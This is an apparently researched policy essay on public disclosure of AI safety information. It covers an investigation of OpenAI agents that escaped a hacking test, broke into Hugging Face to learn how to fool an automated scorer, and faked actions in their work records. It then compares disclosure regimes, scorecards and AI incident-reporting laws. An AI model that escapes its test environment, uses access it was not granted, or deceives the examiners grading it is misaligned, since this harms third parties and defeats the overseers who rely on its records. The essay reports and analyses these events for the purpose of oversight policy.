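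The investigators also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had said in July that the agents wanted the test solutions, but they had worked out how to generate passing answers within hours of setting up the message board. They believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, a check that OpenAI had never switched on. At least 96 of the records that the investigators read, about 7%, contained actions that the agents had faked. Trying to deceive an examiner is a different problem from stealing test solutions, because companies depend on such records to notice misconduct.

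Outside questioning also improved the evidence. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and increased the total to about 1,300 records. Even so, the three investigators had only six days on site and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of those that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its reports to them were deliberately false.

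#### What stayed secret

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The investigation excluded the agents' use of other secret message boards since May, their breach of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and whether the company's safeguards and repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions.

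Cotra says a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as her own. That seems overstated, since she could search 1,300 records and the reader gets thirty quotations. But the report describes what is missing and how the investigators might be wrong, so readers can at least decide how much to trust it.

Members of Congress from both parties wanted OpenAI to disclose more. In a letter to the company's chief executive, Representative Greg Casar complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release (Casar, 2026). The company had not given him the agents' logs or exact instructions. It also had not said how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access, or how many times in the past year a model used internally had exceeded its authority. CyberScoop reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry and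 accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report.

OpenAI might have good reason to withhold some of the logs, because they record how to break into another company's systems. A count of incidents seems less useful to an attacker, and the public could have learned from it whether the July attack was a freak event. OpenAI said in its July update that it had found nothing else as severe. That may still be true, but the news about the wiki followed in September. Within days, researchers had traced the agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, which the agents had edited nearly 30 times.

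### A complaint built on public documents

Sometimes outsiders need only compare what a company has published with what it has done. California's law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

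OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

Without the published framework and the document released with the model, there would have been no complaint and no admission that the wording was unclear. But the dispute was then about how autonomous the model was, and the company's answer depended partly on its staff's private judgement, so the public documents were not enough to settle the question.

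### Objections to the outsiders

Most outsiders lack the expertise to understand this material. Even METR's specialists struggled, despite using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, and a watchdog group without that computing would get little from 1,300 raw records. This is a good reason to publish explanations and summary figures along with the raw data, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing, because scrutiny needs only a few capable readers and companies are poor at guessing who they will be. SiliconANGLE reported that the researchers who exposed the wiki episode rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history.

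A second worry is that outsiders will sensationalise what they find. They sometimes do, and a false alarm can do damage before anyone corrects it. But when agents used other people's access keys to query an FBI website, which could be mistaken for an attack on the FBI, the researchers themselves told Nolan that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database" and had only got around limits on automated access to public crime statistics. Outsiders also make mistakes. Nolan's article dates the Hugging Face attack to August, and published counts of the wiki posts range from more than 15,000 to nearly 20,000. Readers can correct the date from Hugging Face's notice and recount the posts from the wiki's history because both are public, but they can't correct a company's miscount of its own unpublished incidents.

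Outsiders also have agendas. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter laws. Hugging Face's business is open AI, and its chief executive used OpenAI's announcement of the attack to argue that safety "will be solved in the open". But people who need a company's permission to investigate have a bias too. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stood by its conclusions. Hayashi, by contrast, needed nothing from Roche. If the evidence is public, readers who suspect any of these people of bias can check their claims. Otherwise, readers have to guess from people's motives whether the claims are true.

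## Does publishing safety information change what companies do?

The claim of people at risk and the argument from independent scrutiny would both be much stronger if publishing safety information also made companies safer. For decades, governments have required factories, water suppliers and hospitals to publish information about their performance, so economists have been able to measure the effects.

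### From disclosure to conduct

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied eight US systems that force organisations to publish facts in a standard form. They describe an "action cycle", which has roughly four steps:

1. An organisation publishes facts that it would otherwise have kept to itself.
2. People who could use the facts notice and understand them.
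3. Those people change what they do, for example by buying from someone else.
4. The organisation notices the change and improves its conduct to win them back.

Their model example of success is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. Since 1998, restaurants have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window after each inspection. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, and owners soon notice if a C drives customers away. Early research by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants became cleaner and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

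The claim that restaurant grades reduced illness has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began. When the outbreak ended, illness also fell in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

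Attempts to publicise medical errors failed at several steps. Telling a mistake from bad luck often takes an expert investigation, and few people are present when a mistake happens. Surveys suggested that most patients ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctor or family instead. Many patients had little choice of hospital anyway, because of where they lived or what their insurance covered.

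Even if people react, the organisation may respond in the wrong way. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish disclosure laws that have effects from those that are effective, which significantly advance the law's purpose. Food labels, for example, had an unintended effect when they led some dieters to buy "low fat" products that were high in calories. In *Full Disclosure*, a later book covering eighteen policies, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive.

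### The toxic release register

Supporters of disclosure most often point to the Toxics Release Inventory, the yearly public record of chemical releases that Congress created after the Bhopal disaster. The EPA published the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995) found in *Pollution as News* that newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about a company's releases if they were high. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out.

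Some companies then appear to have responded. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the firms whose share prices fell most that day later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This fits the action cycle, with investors as the audience. But we would also expect this pattern if some firms had an unusually dirty year that shocked investors and was followed by a cleaner year anyway.

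Investors reacted in Europe too. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found that shares in listed German firms fell when a European register published their emissions. But none of these results explains why investors cared. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) reviewed several studies of share prices after spills and prosecutions. Those studies suggested that prices fell only by about as much as investors expected the fines and clean-up to cost, with no extra loss for a damaged reputation. If investors reacted to the register for the same reason, its effect depended on regulators who could impose those costs, and publicity would do less in an industry with few penalties.

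Reported releases fell by about 43% in the register's first eleven years, according to the EPA. But nobody had kept a national record before the register, so nobody knows whether releases were already falling, and other pollution rules also applied during those years. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* asked whether disclosure had caused the drop at oil refineries, whose reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet a limit on ordinary air pollution can also reduce its toxic releases.

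Part of the reported fall in releases may not have happened. Companies calculate and report their own releases. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared those reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always record the large drops that companies reported. They also checked the reports against Benford's law, which says that in many natural datasets about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Reports for lead and nitric acid, two closely regulated chemicals, did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some plants were not reporting accurately.

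A company could also lower its figures honestly without making anyone safer. Fung and colleagues note that some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic, and others changed only their definitions or methods of estimation. They still judge that the register reduced harmful releases overall. Cohen adds that a company could leave the top of the ranking of polluters by turning a polluting subsidiary into an outside supplier.

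The law was meant to inform people who lived near the plants, but there is less evidence that they reacted. In *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (2003), Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer studied house prices in Massachusetts. They found no significant fall in prices near dirty plants when the figures came out, and no significant rise as releases fell. Both would be expected if buyers had used the register. They could rule out price increases of more than 0.5%, even from large declines in releases. Buyers may not have understood the figures, or may already have known which plants were dirty. Sanders, however, found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution when the register later added new data.

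Residents may have had more influence as members of a group. Cohen cites a study in which releases fell further in states where more people belonged to environmental organisations. Many corporate environmental managers also told him that they checked how their companies ranked against competitors. The register could therefore have reduced releases even if most buyers ignored it, as long as a few activists and rival managers used it.

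### Drinking water, workplaces and heart surgery

Better evidence comes from laws that applied to some organisations and not others. A 1996 US law required water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations of safety standards. Large suppliers had to mail it to every customer, while small ones could use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that, among suppliers that had to mail the report, the law cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

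Households can rarely switch to another water company, so the threat of losing customers cannot explain this. Managers may have feared complaints, local politicians or embarrassment. This matters for AI because most of the people at risk from it cannot switch companies either. But suppliers tested their own water, and in 2009 Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe reported signs that some in Massachusetts had taken extra samples for bacteria to lower the share of positive tests and avoid a violation.

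The most striking benefit comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations, usually if the penalties reached $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared what happened at nearby workplaces in the same industry when an employer's penalties fell just above or just below this cutoff. Employers on either side of it are much alike, so any difference probably came from the press release. After a press release, the nearby workplaces complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. One press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

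Those press releases described specific failures that government inspectors had already confirmed, and readers could understand them without training. They also served as a warning to other employers. Johnson's results suggest that employers were worried partly about how their own workers would react. His study provides less evidence about the effects of publishing information that a company compiles about itself.

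Publishing a measure of performance can do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for surgeons and hospitals that performed heart bypass operations. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. They found that surgeons operated more on healthier patients, who were less likely to die and raise the published death rates. They also found that costs rose and outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients. Both states had adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of danger that the adjustment misses.

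This study covered only the first few years of report cards, which may have helped more later. Still, if a law made AI companies publish how often their models misbehaved in tests but didn't specify which tests to run, a company could, like those surgeons, improve its figure by choosing easier ones.

### Scorecards for AI companies

The first AI disclosure laws are too recent for studies like these, so most of the evidence comes from scorecards. One of the longest-running is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025.

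The rise in 2024 shows that a scorecard can get companies to publish. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the gain did not last. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google's, Anthropic's and Amazon's fell by between 2 and 6 points.

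Only part of the fall reflects growing secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators that year to "raise the bar" for several of them. They also scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score, 14. But some companies did stop publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

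The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, aims to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Seven outside experts grade them in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table compares the overall scores with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

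| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

Six of the seven companies graded in both editions improved, but their average rose only from 1.40 to 1.47, and the institute changed its indicators between the two. Compared with the December 2025 edition, four companies' letter grades fell and only Meta's rose. No company has scored above a C+ in any of the three editions.

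Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it. Reputational pressure from the index may have kept the companies from retreating further, but it was not enough to protect some of their most important promises. Where companies did more, the law may be the reason. The Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

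*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most had not adopted commitments that a competitor had already made. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have broken their word.

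### Why a transparent company may not be a safe one

The transparency index was designed to measure disclosure, not safety. Its indicators cover details such as how much water a company used for training, its organisation chart and what it paid for licensed data. A company can find it easy to be open about models that pose little danger. IBM led in 2025 with 95 points, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses, and none is among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades on safety.

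A company can also disclose a danger without fixing it. In the 2026 safety index, Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for "existential safety", which covers its preparations for controlling much more capable AI. If it published more about those preparations, its grade for sharing information might rise while the danger stayed the same.

Scores based on documents are an even weaker guide to what a company does. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each framework contained a commitment, but did not judge whether the commitment was any good. A company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything, or ignore what it had written. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a system card after promising to share its test results. A careful company that publishes little could also score worse than a careless one with a long policy. Stelling and colleagues reply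 that companies should publish these commitments anyway. That is reasonable, but the score still measures what a company has promised.

The 2026 safety index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a wide range of tests and worked with outside testers. The index covered evidence up to 3 June. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during one of its hacking tests and broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers may have been right that OpenAI tested its models more thoroughly than its competitors did, but they could not have learned from the published material that the tests themselves were dangerous.

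### Which conditions hold for AI

The successful policies had measures that people could compare, an audience that could put pressure on the organisation, and some check on whether the figures were true. AI companies only partly meet these conditions.

Comparing companies is difficult because they run different tests under different conditions, and scorecards give conflicting results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Lab Watch project gave them 5% and 20%. The rankings differ partly because Stelling and colleagues assessed only the companies' frameworks, while AI Lab Watch considered a wider range of evidence. Companies also change models after release, so a safety test from launch day may not describe the model customers now use. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores nine providers on how well they disclose such changes, and they averaged 44.4% of the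 possible points.

Data on toxic releases were easier to interpret than AI safety information, because more lead in the air is always worse. A high score on a hacking test is a warning to the public, but it can also attract customers who want help finding flaws in software. Raw incident counts can mislead too, because a company with good monitoring will find more incidents than one that barely looks. Ranking companies by those counts would favor the careless ones. Regulators could get more comparable figures by asking every company for the same few facts, such as how long it took to disclose each serious incident after discovering it, along with a description of how it looks for incidents.

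Safety information has an audience, but that audience needs different information from what companies usually publish. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers make different decisions, and that benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. Few people will read a system card before using a chatbot, so pressure on companies is more likely to come from employees, large customers, journalists and legislators.

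AI companies already show some signs of responding to that kind of pressure. OpenAI dropped its threat to a former employee's equity after press coverage. After outsiders exposed its agents' activity on the German wiki, it disclosed six more cases and promised a procedure for reporting others. Two episodes at one company are weak evidence, and the second mainly changed what OpenAI disclosed, not how it controlled its agents. But in both cases the public learned about a specific action by the company, as with Johnson's press releases, and no scorecard has produced such a clear response.

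Accuracy is the condition that AI companies are furthest from meeting. De Marchi and Hamilton could check reports of lead emissions against government monitors, but outsiders have no equivalent way to check reports of incidents inside an AI company unless the incidents leave traces on someone else's website. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, which may discourage false promises but also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. A law that required companies to report specific incidents and let inspectors examine the underlying records would be much closer to the workplace policy that Johnson studied.

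## Safety information that reaches governments but not the public

If officials already have a company's safety information, the public may not need it. Few people would ever read an AI risk assessment, while a regulator can question the company, compare it with its competitors and keep the details away from people who might misuse them. Several new laws take this approach to incident reports and to assessments of internal deployment. Companies must give them to a government office, which keeps them confidential. This protects the public only if four things are true:

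1. The office receives the information that matters.
2. It can tell whether the information is accurate and complete.
3. It acts on what it learns.
4. It warns people when they need to know.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law does not cover a dangerous model that needed less computing power. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each large developer must publish its safety framework. With every new or substantially changed model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

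The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, so readers at least know that something is missing. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives safety information from AI developers that it does not have to release to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The risk assessments,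 incident reports and reports from employee whistleblowers are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law.

From 2027 the office will send the legislature and governor a yearly report on incidents. It must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Few companies are large enough to have incidents of this kind, so the office may have to be vague to stop readers from guessing which company had which incident.

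The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or altering it, as well as other catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody in the wiki incident, so the company probably had no duty to report it to California. In that case, the office would have learned about it from the news.

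Even a narrow duty may produce reports that would not otherwise exist. Shortly before the law took effect, the Foundation Model Transparency Index found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's freedom of information law does not cover the confidential reports. The act's publication rules closely resemble California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident after they have good reason to believe it occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

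New York's first yearly summary is not due until 2028. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to add further publication requirements, including for information about past incidents. New York could therefore give the public much more information than California does, without passing another law.

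### The European Union

The European Union gives its regulator more safety information, but gives the public relatively little. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a Code of Practice or in other ways. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

The safety chapter of the Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a company to give the Commission's AI Office a full "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The only redactions it may make are those that national security law requires. The report must include:

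- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would change that judgement;
- all the test results that bear on the risks;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and their limitations.

Random samples are useful because a company cannot pick records that make it look good. But when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose the first set of records.

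Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has 2 days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could count as a serious incident even if nobody was hurt. The company should also report any related patterns it has detected, including data on near misses.

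The public gets summaries of the company's safety framework and Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

| | Open to the public | For government only | Time allowed to report incidents |
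|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Assessments of internal deployment; incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York (from 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary | Full Model Report; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

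Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and to delete it once they no longer need it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). A historian or journalist who asks for a report years later may find that officials have deleted it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies could also use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators.

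Article 78 does leave authorities free to issue warnings but, unlike the Aarhus Convention, it doesn't say when they must.

### Can officials check what they receive?

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California has no systematic way to verify that companies are complying. It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. But the incident reports are confidential, so journalists cannot tell whether a company has left something out, and no watchdog could make a complaint like the Midas Project's about a missing incident.

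A year after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, studied how California should implement it. The resulting paper, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), is more positive about the law than Americans for Responsible Innovation is. It argues that the law can produce evidence for better rules later, but concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

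These are the first two conditions that the case for telling only the regulator depends on. Singer also worked on the state report that inspired the law, so he has little reason to exaggerate the law's gaps. He and his colleagues note that some dangers have become real since the law passed, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

Federal legislation could fill some of these gaps. One bill would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to Merken and Scarcella. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that Congress had enacted none of the three main proposals on advanced AI as of 4 December 2026.

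Federal law requires a publicly traded company to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to them. But someone whose hospital or bank faces the same danger may have to wait for an anonymized yearly summary.

### Freedom of information requests

People can often request information that governments hold but do not publish. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to decide. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue, and the agency has to justify the refusal to a judge. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release the non-exempt parts that it can reasonably separate.

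The Freedom of Information Act covers records that federal agencies hold. It does not cover incident logs that exist only inside an AI company, or records held by California's Office of Emergency Services. It is also slow. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates requests for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* that requests reached a record 1.7 million in the last fiscal year and that the backlog was also a record. Simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days, and many reporters now use the law only when researching books.

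There are nine exemptions, of which four matter most for AI:

- Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national security.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from disclosure.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government.
- Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that would be privileged in court, such as legal advice and officials' discussions before a decision.

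The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 much broader in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps. Since 1974, many courts had allowed agencies to withhold information of this kind only if releasing it was likely to substantially harm a company's competitive position. The trial judge found such harm unlikely and ordered the department to release the figures.

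The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The three dissenting justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

Most unpublished AI test results would meet the majority's test, because the company keeps them private and officials usually promise to do the same. Under an amendment that Congress passed in 2016, an agency must still foresee some harm from release to withhold them. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that this harm must be to the commercial or financial interests of the company that submitted the information. But Exemption 4 applies even if the public's need to know outweighs that harm. Test results showing that a model can help someone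 attack a power grid could therefore be exempt, even if they were of enormous public interest.

EU law is more flexible than US law. Under a 2001 regulation on access to documents, the Commission can refuse a request in order to protect a company's commercial interests, but not if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Watchdogs may therefore have a better chance of getting part of a Model Report from the Commission than an equivalent document from the US government, provided that EU officials haven't deleted the report.

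### The secret federal testing framework

In August 2026 the White House said it had finished a "voluntary" framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release, but described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy, a non-profit watchdog, requested the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group sued four federal bodies on 1 September to enforce the request. The defendants were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

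Protect Democracy argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group as describing a "secret de facto regulatory regime". A week after the lawsuit, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

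In a joint report to the court on 15 September, the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four categories of records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Protect Democracy wanted the text of the framework, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the "trusted partners" under the framework, and the legal authority for both schemes.

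The administration nevertheless declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and that all of them were exempt in full. An index described what it was withholding:

| Records | Exemptions claimed |
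|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages, dated 31 July | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by statute) and 5 (internal) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, seven pages, dated 24 May | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies, 46 pages, identifying partners cleared to use a model before its release | 1, 3 and 4 (commercial) |

The index mentioned no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. The government based its Exemption 3 claim on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information. It also claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

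The commercial claim is plausible for the list of partners. The government said the partner list came from companies' confidential customer lists, which an agency can protect fairly easily after *Argus Leader*. But the partner list also shows which organisations the government has cleared to use powerful AI before anyone else, and the public would need the names to find out whether the government favoured some of them unfairly.

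Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. Companies can hardly follow rules they haven't seen, so the government has presumably shown at least some of the rules to participating companies. Some passages may describe real secrets, such as how officials test a model's ability to attack military networks. But the seven pages very likely also contain information that the government could release safely, such as how long a review takes or whether a company can appeal.

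Exemption 5 does not clearly cover a finished policy. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the protection for officials' deliberations does not let an agency keep its "working law" secret. The government also invoked a separate privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. A judge can read the pages in private to decide whether these claims are valid.

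The only government record listed on legal authority is the draft order. Without the rules or their legal basis, the public cannot tell whether officials are acting properly on the test results they receive, or whether a company that refused to take part would face any consequences. Outsiders therefore cannot assess the third condition, that regulators act on what they learn.

Governments can publish their findings about AI models. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes released results from joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which published an evaluation in September 2025 criticising models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone could download those models, so the centre did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. A testing body that depends on American companies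 for access may find it harder to criticise them as bluntly.

### The infant sleeper

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has long faced legal limits on telling the public about dangers it knows of. Before it publishes information that would let people identify a manufacturer, Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act normally requires it to give the company at least 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. The Commission must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair. If it overrules the company's objections, it must give further notice, and the company can ask a court to stop publication.

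The rules are even stricter for reports that companies must file about their own dangerous products. The Commission usually cannot release one unless the company agrees, or unless the Commission takes formal action over the product or finds that public safety requires release. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* that section 6(b) also restricts what the Commission can release under the Freedom of Information Act. Consumer groups in that case had been trying to get accident reports about televisions since 1974.

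Governments have a good reason to withhold some of this information. An accident report may blame the wrong product, and a government warning can ruin a small company before anyone corrects the mistake. But delaying publication can leave people using a product that the government has reason to think is deadly.

In 2009 Fisher-Price introduced the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held babies at an incline. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warned in May 2018 that babies had died in "inclined sleep products" after rolling over. It did not name a brand, so parents who owned a Rock 'n Play could not tell whether any of the deaths had happened in one.

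The Commission and Fisher-Price finally warned about the Rock 'n Play by name on 5 April 2019, saying that ten babies had died in it since 2015. Three days later the magazine *Consumer Reports* linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths. The magazine was able to investigate because the Commission had mistakenly sent it records without removing product names. On 12 April Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers. By January 2023 the Commission had received reports of about 100 deaths in the product, at least eight of them after the recall.

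Section 6(b) only partly explains the delay. The Commission could have found that public safety required faster disclosure, and investigators often struggle to establish why a baby died. In April 2021, after a child had died, the Commission warned people to stop using a Peloton treadmill over the company's objections, so officials can issue warnings under section 6(b) if they are determined enough. But the rules made it easier for the Commission to wait for Fisher-Price's agreement, and the public learned the fuller death count only because of a clerical error.

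California's yearly incident summary could have the same weakness as the 2018 warning. People would learn that some company's model had deceived its developers, but a hospital using three models would not know whether that model was one of them. The law lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but it creates no procedure for publicly naming the model. A regulator that wanted to warn the public would have to work out how much it could say.

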